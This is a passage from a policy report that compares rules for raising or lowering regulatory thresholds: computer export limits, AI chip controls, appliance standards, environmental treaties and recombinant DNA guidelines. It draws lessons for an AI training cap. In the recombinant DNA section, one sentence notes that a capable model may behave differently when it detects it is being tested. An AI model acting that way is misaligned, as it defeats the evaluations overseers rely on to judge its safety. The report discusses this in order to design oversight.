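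The law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, applied the delay to any "new level", so lowering the number took as long as raising it. If intelligence officers had found in March 1999 that a Chinese laboratory was designing warheads on computers of 1,800 MTOPS, the president could have proposed a level of 1,500 that day, but exporters wouldn't have had to notify anyone under it until September. The president could separately require licences at once, so the delay was less dangerous than it looks. The drafters probably never thought about a lower number, because the question about foreign sellers makes little sense for one.

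Congress made it easier to add countries to the list than to remove them. The president could add a country immediately, but removing one took a report and 120 days. The law also barred the president from removing certain nuclear-armed states and states outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which meant China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Only new legislation could take those five off the list. But by 2002, the level of computing power that triggered notification was 95 times what it had been in 1997, so being on the list had far less effect.

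Congress cut the 180-day wait to 60 days in October 2000. Representatives David Dreier and Zoe Lofgren, both from California, had proposed 30 days in U.S. Congress' *HR 3680*. In the House debate of May 2000, printed in the Congressional Record's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Lofgren asked why computers should get a longer review than tanks and missiles, and complained that the rules treated Sony's PlayStation 2 as a supercomputer. Dreier offered 60 days as a compromise. The administration had asked for 30 to 60 days in 1997, so it got what it wanted within three years, through ordinary legislation.

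The delay also applied to fewer thresholds than it seemed to. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee that the licence level for civilian customers rose on the day of the announcement, while the notification level and the licence level for military customers rose later. In March 2000, a university in Beijing could therefore buy a 15,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, but the seller still had to notify the government and give it ten days to object.

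### Five reports to Congress

Johnson worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO reviewed the justifications for the five increases that followed the 1997 act and found them all inadequate.

In the first report, from July 1999, the administration didn't assess how military uses of the faster computers would affect national security. Officials called the machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable" but defined neither term. The next two reports, in February and August 2000, covered only selected military uses and left out clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) notes that engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, two and a half times the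 new limit of 28,000.

The administration's fourth report justified raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001. Westin (2001) testified for GAO in *High Performance Computer Export Controls* that the report met only one of the three requirements. The report didn't mention that a computer at the new limit could run all but four of the 194 significant military applications identified in an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments.

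The fifth was the weakest on market evidence, which was supposed to be the administration's strong point. In August 2001, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports had written to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher limit. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market in early 2002. The administration named ten companies that would make them. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing such a server. Commerce officials hadn't done their own study of foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

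The first three reports came with a 180-day wait and the last two with a 60-day wait, and all five were poor. Five cases assessed by a single reviewer can't prove much, but they don't suggest that a longer delay produced a better argument. The likely reason is that a bad report had no consequences for the administration. The new level took effect when the wait ended, whatever GAO had concluded, unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

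The longer delay gave the auditors time to report before a new notification level took effect. GAO published its criticisms of the July 1999 and August 2000 reports about two months before the corresponding levels took effect. Under the 60-day rule, Westin testified on 15 March 2001, only five days before the effective date set in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). GAO's review of the 2002 increase came out five months too late. If Congress had allowed an increase only after GAO certified that the report answered all three questions, the delay would have become an evidence test for loosening, and officials would have had a reason to answer the questions.

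### Whether the limit fell behind the market

In 1999 and 2000, the notification level fell behind advances in computing. Reinsch had testified in 1997 that American companies were exporting about two computers a week that the rule would cover. From February 1998 to September 2000, the government received 3,764 notifications, or about 27 a week, even though the level had already risen twice. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2001 a new desktop computer ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the original level would have covered ordinary office computers.

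But the old level caught some worrying sales while it lasted. Officials asked exporters to apply for a licence in 204 of those 3,764 cases and did not approve 165 of the applications. Some of the 165 were incomplete, and the government never determined how dangerous the other sales would have been. Still, each month of delay kept this check in place for computers that the administration had already decided to stop checking.

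From 2001, officials raised the limit before the market reached it. Westin pointed out that the increase to 85,000 came almost a year before the Defense Department expected other countries to reach that speed by clustering. The six-month waiting period may have encouraged this by giving officials a reason to set limits for the following year's computers. In July 1999, for example, they based the delayed levels on machines they expected to be on sale in July 2000. The waiting period can't be the whole explanation, because the licence level of 85,000 took effect at once and was also based on a forecast.

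Keeping the limit at 85,000 would have harmed exporters very little. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above that speed and approved 15 of them. Japan sold none to China, Russia or India that year, so there was little sign of the foreign competition that American companies feared.

The administration's best reply came from the State Department, which accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps but argued that nobody could control computing power any longer because buyers could link smaller machines into clusters. However, the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster wasn't as capable as a single fast computer, and GAO's experts thought clusters were harder to run than to build. Neither side showed whether the additional exports helped a weapons programme. On the available evidence, the delay did some good by postponing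 the loosening of the limit, but it did almost nothing to improve the reasons given for loosening it.

### Changing what officials counted

By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank all wanted to abandon MTOPS, which measured the performance of clusters and newer processor designs poorly. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote to GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. Congress never changed it, and the 1997 act still refers to MTOPS, but the Commerce Department replaced the measure in its own regulations in April 2006.

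The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision (64-bit) floating-point operations. The number each processor can perform per second is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which are common in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The sum of these results is the computer's score in weighted teraflops (WT). The limit of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 WT.

Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the rule became looser. A first-generation Itanium processor could perform about 3.2 billion such operations per second, so a server with 32 of them scored 32 × 0.0032 × 0.3, or about 0.03 WT. That server was close to the limit under the old measure, but the new one let an exporter ship a machine 24 times as powerful. Four years of ordinary hardware progress would have justified an increase of about seven times.

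The comparison would be different for a vector supercomputer, which counted three times as heavily as an ordinary machine of the same speed. There were good technical reasons for that, and the old measure was broken. But changing the measure is an easy way to loosen a limit without debating the number. A treaty could require the council to calculate the old limit's equivalent under the new measure for several typical systems, and to treat anything higher as an increase. The limit in WT also rose later, reaching 29 by 2018.

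Regulators can also tighten a limit by changing what it measures. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China a version of its best chip with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. A year later, the department dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the modified chip under the restrictions even though the processing limit was no lower.

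### A threshold that could raise itself

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first American export control on AI model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP whose developers kept the weights private. Developers generally needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

The threshold would have risen automatically, because the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). If any company, including a Chinese one, had released the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models below roughly that level would have become exempt without a vote, a report or a delay.

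Tying the threshold to the best model with published weights makes sense for an export control, because there is no point in stopping a rival from buying a model worse than one it can download for free. But nobody can recall published weights, so the threshold could only rise, making the control looser.

The mechanism never operated. By 13 May 2025, no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That day, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

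### The H200 and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The same administration has since loosened the limits on chips. The current measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. Officials had been refusing licences for chips of that class by default. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000.

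The licence threshold stayed at 4,800 throughout. Officials changed only how they would treat applications, so an amendment rule protecting the threshold would not have slowed them down. They can tighten controls just as quickly. In April 2025, the department required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the administration reversed itself three months later.

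Members of Congress have tried to get a say in such decisions, mainly by proposing the AI OVERWATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bill as it stood on 4 December 2026. For at least 18 months, the bill would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

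An earlier House version borrowed the procedure for reviewing arms sales. Officials notify Congress of a licence, and the licence goes ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of each house, so after a veto 34 senators are enough to let a sale proceed. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on AI evaluation has a far stronger default, because a new definition would fail if Congress did nothing.

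The ban on Blackwell-class chips doesn't depend on a vote over each licence, so it would constrain the president much more. But if it lasted only the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028, and sales could then resume under whatever policy the president preferred.

The politics have changed quickly. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the annual defence bill. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI OVERWATCH Act, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the earlier bill. In July 2026, members of Congress moved to put three export measures into the next defence bill, and China's government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the chair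 of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that this was the last approval they needed to join the bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The measures were not yet law on 4 December.

### How far the precedent fits a training ban

An export limit no longer serves its purpose once the rival has the product. If a Chinese laboratory can build a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS, refusing to sell it a computer of 30,000 MTOPS achieves little. This is why officials could treat "widely available" as a sufficient reason to loosen a limit, and why the AI Diffusion Rule tied a threshold to open-weight models.

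The same reasoning is much weaker for a ban meant to prevent accidents. Suppose each developer that trains above the cap has an independent 5 percent chance per year of catastrophically losing control of a model. If one developer outside the treaty does this, the annual risk is 5 percent, and if the council responds by letting a second one train, the risk rises to almost 10 percent. The first violation makes the ban less valuable, but the second developer still adds nearly as much danger as the first. A council should therefore not accept "somebody else already has it" as evidence that a higher cap is safe.

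The export reasoning partly applies to dangers from misuse. If criminals can already download a model that helps them make a biological weapon, banning another equally capable model protects few people. A treaty could let the council consider, for particular dangers, whether similar models are already available, provided it must also assess the risk of accidents.

As hardware improved, a fixed export limit covered more and more ordinary computers, so it became stricter and exporters had to lobby for increases. A fixed training cap becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, so those who want it to stay equally strict have to get it lowered. The 1997 act's 180-day wait for every new number delayed increases in the export limit, but in a training ban the same wait would mostly delay cuts. If efficiency triples each year, a commonly cited rate, effective compute under the cap would grow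 by about 70 percent in the 180 days before a cut took effect. A drafter who borrows the waiting period should therefore apply it only to increases.

Mistaken exports were also easier to reverse. Sun's computer came back from China within the year, and Russia agreed after two years of negotiations to move the IBM machines out of its weapons laboratory. If the council raises a training cap by mistake and a developer publishes the resulting model, the model can't be recalled.

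The imbalance in who asks for changes probably carries over to AI thresholds. Computer makers had sales at stake and kept asking for higher limits, while the one successful push to tighten them came from a small nonprofit and a House committee after a scandal. Officials also relied on the companies for market forecasts because they hadn't paid for their own. A council that depends on AI developers to tell it what models above the cap can do will be in the same position. It could avoid this by funding its own tests before anyone asks for an increase.

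## One-way rules in environmental law and treaties

Unlike the export law of 1997, which only delayed looser limits, American law on household appliances forbids them. Since 1987, the Department of Energy has been allowed to tighten efficiency standards but not to weaken them. Several environmental treaties also favour tightening, though less absolutely, and most have been in force long enough to show how governments and companies behave when they can't easily loosen a limit.

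### Appliances that may only become more efficient

Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. Lawyers call this the anti-backsliding provision, and it means the Secretary can tighten a standard but not relax it.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit explained the origin of the ban on weakening federal appliance efficiency standards. Congress started with efficiency labels in 1975 and ordered mandatory standards in 1978. The Department of Energy missed several deadlines, then decided in 1983 that none of nine priority products needed a standard. After another court rejected that decision, environmentalists and manufacturers negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed in 1987. The law set the first standards itself, required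 the department to review them on a schedule, and prohibited the department from weakening them. In return, manufacturers got a provision that stopped most states from setting their own standards.

The ratchet's first serious test came in January 2001. Two days after George W. Bush took office, the department published a standard that raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. A unit rated 13 uses about 23 percent less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling. The manufacturers' trade association asked for 12, which would have saved about 17 percent.

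The new administration postponed the rule's effective date twice, the second time indefinitely, and in May 2002 it replaced the standard of 13 with one of 12. It argued that this wasn't backsliding because the higher standard had never taken effect. It also wrote a definition that kept the ratchet from applying until the department had finished reconsidering a standard.

The Second Circuit rejected all of this in January 2004. It held that the ratchet applies as soon as the department publishes a standard, even though manufacturers have years to comply. Otherwise the department could escape the ratchet forever by reconsidering every new standard or suspending its effective date. An AI treaty would need to settle the same point. If a council lowers its cap to 10^23 FLOP from next January, and a new majority postpones the date in December, the treaty would need to specify whether the postponement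 counts as loosening.

The trade association had a reasonable objection to the higher standard. It argued that in too many states the energy savings wouldn't cover the higher price, so people would keep old, inefficient units or go without (Supply House Times, *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER*). If that had proved true, the department could not have corrected the mistake. The department's forecasts are sometimes wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) gives the example of industrial pumps, where the department cut its estimate of the possible savings by a third between 2016 and 2021.

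Anyone who thinks a new standard is too strict has 60 days to challenge it in court, and such challenges can still succeed. Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, reports that in August 2026 an appeals court ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 rule for ovens, stoves and cooktops. But a court reviews whether the department had good reasons when it acted, so a challenge doesn't help much if the evidence changes ten years later.

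### The rollback attempt since 2025

In May 2025, the department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, 24 of them concerning efficiency standards. Its main legal argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), is that the ratchet protects only the standards Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo anything it added later. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that this would let the department return to requirements from before modern lighting existed.

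The argument is hard to reconcile with the 2004 decision, which protected a standard the department itself had set. The department has a better case on water, because another appeals court concluded in a separate dispute that Congress had never authorized it to regulate how much water dishwashers and washing machines use.

As of late August 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 21 of the 24 actions as proposals and one as a request for information. Only two were final rules in effect, and neither changed a numerical limit. One stopped treating a group of gas products as covered by the law. The other repealed the definition of "showerhead". The law limits the water each showerhead may use, so without a definition, a manufacturer can argue that a fixture with several nozzles is several showerheads.

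The numerical standards had mostly survived fifteen months of pressure from the department, though no court had yet ruled on its new arguments. But the ratchet doesn't bind Congress, which in 2025 revoked three recent standards, for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority of each house cancel a new rule if the president agrees. That law also forbids an agency to issue a substantially similar rule again unless Congress authorises it, so the department now faces a legal barrier to tightening the standards for those three products.

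The House passed a bill in February 2026 that would go further and let the department revoke standards in general. The bill then went to a Senate committee.

In July 2026, the Department of Energy instead proposed making standards harder to strengthen. Under its *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), a new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10 percent or save a very large amount of energy nationally. The procedures would bind the department only when its action might make standards stricter. The department says they would make the process more predictable and help it weigh costs and benefits. The DOE Alumni Network, in *DOE’s Proposed Process Rule Revisions*, calls the framework asymmetrical because the department would still have more flexibility to weaken a standard than to strengthen one. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, an advocacy group, calculates that the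 threshold could block a single standard that would lower energy bills by as much as $35 billion.

A threshold like this can block many rules while giving up fairly little of the energy savings. The Congressional Research Service applied an earlier, smaller threshold to 26 rules from 2013 to 2017. It would have blocked 14 of them, which accounted for only 8 percent of the savings.

Manufacturers support the new process, but *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026) reports that they don't want it to apply to standards the department has already finalised. Presumably they have started paying for new designs and don't want to compete with cheaper, less efficient ones. Companies that fought a limit can come to defend it once they have spent money on compliance. AI developers would have less reason to switch sides, because a company that obeys a training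 ban has no new product to protect.

The ratchet has also shifted fights to the period before a standard is published. Officials signed four new standards in 2016, but the next administration didn't publish them. Publication makes a standard permanent, so this was the last chance to stop them. A court ordered the department to issue the standards, and they came out in January 2020.

The evidence is less clear on whether the ratchet has made officials reluctant to tighten at all. In 2021, 33 rulemakings were late, about half the programme's inventory. The delays could reflect reluctance, but the department blames a schedule it can't keep up with, and the backlog started in the 1990s. Tightening continued, though slowly, and under a later court settlement the department agreed to release 20 final rules in 2023 and 2024.

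### Chemical exemptions that expire

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts chemicals that last a long time in the environment and build up in living things. A country that can't stop using one immediately may register for an exemption. Article 4 ends each exemption five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect, unless the members' conference agrees to extend it by up to five years. A country asking for an extension has to submit a report justifying it. Once no country holds a particular exemption, no country can register for it again.

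The drafters wanted to keep temporary exemptions from becoming permanent. Suppose ten countries have exemptions for a pesticide, and nine find substitutes. When the tenth country's exemption expires, the use ends everywhere, and a company can't later revive it by persuading one friendly government to register.

This worked for some of the original chemicals. China had exemptions for chlordane and mirex, which it used against termites. The exemptions expired in May 2009, and China banned both chemicals. Few countries still depended on them by then, so it was not a very demanding test.

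The drafters set no end date for uses they expected to be needed long term. Countries may still use DDT against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, for example, under a separate category with regular reviews. Members can also get around the closing rule by amending the treaty's list to create a new exemption. They banned UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, in 2023, and two years later added an exemption for its use in aircraft.

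The treaty covered 12 chemicals at first and now covers more than 30, so the expiry rule hasn't stopped its members from adding bans. No member has left, but members have an easier option, since they can reject a new listing within a year. Some, including China and India, have declared that each new listing binds them only if they ratify it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, partly because Congress couldn't agree on how to handle later additions.

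A training ban could copy the Stockholm Convention's expiry rule for exemptions but not its opt-out, because the country that most wanted to train could opt out, and the ban would then do very little. The institute's draft sets no end date for its exemptions. Under a Stockholm-style clause, a hospital group with permission to train above the cap would have to justify it again, and that route would eventually close to everyone. The convention's five-year period would be far too long for AI, however.

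### Faster cuts without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most treaties change slowly because each member has to ratify every amendment. Article 2(9) lets members change the reduction schedule for chemicals the protocol already controls at a meeting, without ratification. They decide by consensus if possible. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice goes out.

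The drafters expected the science to change, and it changed quickly. The original schedule would have halved developed countries' use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. In 2007, they brought forward the phase-out of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many products. All these decisions passed by consensus, so nobody knows how a member would behave after losing a vote.

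This procedure can relax controls as well as tighten them, though people often describe it as if it could only speed up cuts. The text refers to "further adjustments and reductions" and lets members decide their scope, amount and timing. An adjustment that isn't a reduction could delay a phase-out or raise a limit, and would need the same vote. In 2018, members used the procedure for a small relaxation, letting countries use some of the CFC replacements for additional purposes after 2020, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment, within an existing allowance.

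Parties to the Montreal Protocol used exemptions to relax its ban on methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005 except for critical uses. In 2004, each country's limit was 30 percent of what it had used in 1991. In 2005, the United States got exemptions for about 37 percent, which was more than the earlier limit, though some of that had to come from existing stocks. But countries had to apply again for each new period, and as substitutes improved, the exemptions shrank until hardly any remained.

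Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and none has left. The amendment rule probably deserves only part of the credit. It let members respond quickly to progress on substitutes, without waiting for almost two hundred countries to ratify each change. Chemical companies also found substitutes they could sell, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside.

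The power to make binding cuts without ratification would be just as useful for a compute cap, which has to keep falling to stay equally strict. But the same clause would also let a two-thirds vote raise the cap. A drafter who wants to allow only cuts without ratification should write "reductions" and leave out "adjustments".

### The whaling moratorium

Under the 1946 whaling convention, the International Whaling Commission needs the votes of three-quarters of the members voting, whether it wants to raise or lower a catch limit. A member that objects within 90 days isn't bound by the change.

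For a long time, this protected whalers. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the commission set catch limits higher than its scientists advised, and Antarctic whale populations collapsed. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 in a dispute over quotas, though both soon returned. Members' ability to leave or object can make even a dangerously loose limit hard to tighten.

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many countries that didn't hunt whales joined the International Whaling Commission. In July 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The measure needed three-quarters of the yes and no votes, so it would still have passed if one country had switched from yes to no, but would have failed if two had.

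The text requires the commission to keep the ban under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects and "consider modification", but it doesn't specify what happens afterwards. Unless three-quarters of the members agree on another number, the limit stays at zero.

The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee developed a cautious formula for calculating the catches a whale population could sustain, and recommended it unanimously. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the formula the next year but wanted an inspection system before using it, and its members never agreed on one. Some opponents of whaling reasonably doubted that whalers would report honestly, because the Soviet Union had secretly killed huge numbers of protected whales. Others objected to killing any whales,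 regardless of population estimates.

In 2006, supporters of whaling won a vote of 33 to 32 on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, and changing catch limits required a three-quarters majority. If a bare majority had been enough, the vote might have ended the moratorium.

Japan had objected to the moratorium in 1982 but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It then hunted under a clause that lets members kill whales for research, and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify as research. In 2018, Japan proposed a package that would have reopened commercial whaling and made it easier to change catch limits. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the next June and resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019.

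Japan's exit is the clearest harm from a limit that members could not loosen. The commission lost its power over one of the main whaling countries, which now sets its own limits and added fin whales to its hunt in 2024. Japan had waited almost thirty years after the promised review was due, and its complaint that the commission had stopped acting on its own scientists' advice had some merit.

But the supermajority wasn't the whole reason, because Japan failed to win even a simple majority in the 2018 vote. Its departure did little damage to whales. Japan's research hunts had been taking about 640 whales a year, most of them in the Antarctic. Japan stopped hunting there when it left, and its total limit for 2020 in its own waters was 383.

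Other whaling countries have avoided the moratorium in different ways. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The official limit for commercial whaling has been zero since the 1980s, but it has never bound every whaling country.

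### The Antarctic mining ban and its exit clause

In 1988, the countries that govern Antarctica finished a convention that would have allowed supervised mining. Australia and France then refused to join it, and in 1991 the same group adopted a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol took effect in January 1998.

Until 2048, lifting the ban on Antarctic mining requires the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every country with a vote on Antarctic affairs. From then on, any of them can call a review conference, where a change needs a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 that had a vote in 1991. The change takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of those 26. The ban also cannot simply lapse, because any change must come with a binding legal system for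 deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

So 20 of the 26 could approve mining in 2048, but any one of the 26 could still keep the ban in force by not ratifying the change. But if an agreed change hasn't taken effect within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The earliest exit by this route would be around 2053.

The United States insisted on the exit clause. It was willing to ban mining for fifty years, but it declined to accept an earlier text in June 1991 because it thought the ban would be too hard to lift, since one other country could extend it forever. It agreed to sign once the negotiators had added a way out. Among these treaties, this is the best evidence that making a rule hard to loosen can deter governments from tightening it, as the formal models predict.

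The clause weakens the veto that comes before it, especially when countries want to mine enough to leave. Suppose Chile is the only country that hasn't ratified an agreed mining system. Chile can keep the ban legally in force, but the countries that want to mine can leave and then mine under no system, so Chile might do better to ratify.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has faced little pressure so far, because mining there would be extremely expensive and there are easier places to find minerals. Its survival since 1998 is therefore weak evidence of how it would hold up if countries wanted to mine. The exception for research is the weakest part of the ban for now, because the same seismic survey can serve both geology and oil exploration. In 2020, a Russian state company announced a large estimate of Antarctic oil and gas after one of its surveys, and other governments asked whether the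 work was really research.

A training ban would come under pressure from the day it took effect. Because AI moves so fast, an exit that takes at least five years would also be of little use, both to those who want to leave and to those who want warning.

### Recombinant DNA rules that became looser

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and inserting it into another. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They paused certain experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to start with strict precautions and adjust them as they learned more.

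The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by required containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions, to P4, the kind of facility used for the deadliest germs. Putting human DNA into bacteria required P4, or P3 with a weakened strain that scientists would first have to develop and test.

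Evidence of safety then accumulated quickly. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, could not easily become an epidemic germ. In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists also put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the DNA did not infect the mice. Some other forms of the DNA did, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics cited those results as a reason for caution.

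NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978 and 1980, and in 1982 it dropped the list of prohibited experiments, though a few kinds still needed special approval. By then, most recombinant DNA work was exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment, and nobody has traced an epidemic to any of it.

A strict ratchet would have kept the 1976 rules in force. Very few laboratories had P4 facilities, so most work with human genes would have stayed out of reach. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to take its materials to a military laboratory in England. After weeks of work there, the team found it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. The company Genentech succeeded the same year with a human insulin gene that it had built from chemicals. The strictest rules didn't apply to genes made this way. Regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

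The total harm from such a ratchet is impossible to calculate. The first product had a substitute, since diabetics already used insulin from pigs and cattle. But biologists now use these methods almost everywhere, including in vaccines, cancer drugs and basic research. A ratchet that delayed them by even a few years would have led to many deaths, to prevent a danger that turned out to be small. Some of the work would also have moved to other countries, or to private companies, which the guidelines didn't bind.

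In 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA. None passed, so NIH could still revise its own guidelines after public notice and advice from a committee. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute, relaxing any of them might have required another bill.

An evidence test would probably have done far less harm than a ratchet. From 1978, the NIH director had to determine that a major change posed no significant risk to health or the environment, and NIH still kept relaxing the rules. A supermajority of specialists would probably also have agreed to relax them by 1980.

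The NIH case is weaker support for loosening an AI cap on a similar timetable. NIH could test the dangerous experiment in a sealed laboratory with mice, and it learned a lot about the ordinary experiments from the result. A council has no equally good substitute for training a model above its cap, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. But NIH got its evidence by allowing a few carefully contained experiments that it would not have let most laboratories do. A ban that allows no such tests could stay too strict because nobody could find out that it was.

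### Which rules held, and who left

The six cases differ so much that a simple count would be misleading, but they can be compared on the same two questions.

| Rule | Did it hold under pressure? | Did members leave, or did the rule deter tightening? |
|---|---|---|
| US appliance standards | It stopped the department in 2004 and has mostly held since 2025, but Congress revoked three new standards | Officials withheld four standards before they became permanent; others still got stricter |
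| Stockholm exemptions | Yes for some old pesticides, with little pressure; members later added an exemption for another chemical | No member left, and bans multiplied, but members can refuse new ones |
| Montreal adjustments | The schedule got stricter; large exemptions for methyl bromide later shrank | No member left, and cuts accelerated |
| Whaling moratorium | The official limit has stayed at zero, with hunting outside it | Iceland left in 1992 and Japan in 2019 |
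| Antarctic mining ban | Nobody has seriously tested it | The United States wouldn't accept the ban without a way out |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | No one-way rule; NIH relaxed them on evidence | Researchers accepted strict rules that they expected to change |

The limits held best where people could do without what was restricted. CFCs and old termite poisons had substitutes, and nobody needs Antarctic oil yet. Methyl bromide was harder to replace, and governments promptly exempted a great deal of it. Frontier AI has no close substitute, and the companies and governments that want it expect enormous gains from it. The Montreal Protocol's good record is therefore a poor guide to how an AI cap would fare, whatever the cap's amendment rule.

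When pressure to relax a limit was strong, governments and industries usually found ways around it without changing the number. Officials redefined "showerhead," Japan hunted whales under a research exemption, and American farmers got exemptions. The ratchets and supermajority rules protected the official limits quite well, but an AI treaty would need to require the same vote to change its definitions and exemptions as to relax its limits.

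Countries leave treaties with one-way rules less often than critics of such rules might expect. This is partly because the treaties with the most members often let them opt out of the parts they dislike. A training ban can't offer that option, and it is much more vulnerable to a single departure. After Japan left the International Whaling Commission, the other countries' protection of Antarctic whales still worked. If a country with a large share of the world's AI chips left a training ban, it could build the system the ban was supposed to prevent, and the remaining members would be no safer for having obeyed.

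A cap that loosens whenever a powerful member threatens to leave won't restrain anyone, but the whaling dispute suggests a more limited concession. The commission promised a review without saying what result would reopen whaling, then asked for an inspection system after its scientists had finished the formula. A council could list its conditions for a higher cap at the start, and require 11 of its 15 members to agree before adding another. A government that wanted larger models would then know what evidence to produce, and five members could block a new condition meant only to keep the cap in place. Those five could also block a response to an unforeseen danger, so the list would need an exception for new evidence of serious harm.

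## Developers' efforts to raise AI thresholds

Computer makers all pushed export limits in the same direction, but lobbying over AI thresholds is more mixed. Some of the people who wrote the EU's safety code want a higher threshold there, and some developers have asked for stricter rules than governments adopted. Companies have also done better at delaying and narrowing AI laws than at changing the thresholds in them.

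### The dispute over 10^25

By mid-2025, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had critics outside the industry. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about AI risk, also supported a revision and wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk.

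Bengio helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafting chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, look at measures other than compute, and set up a fast and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption.

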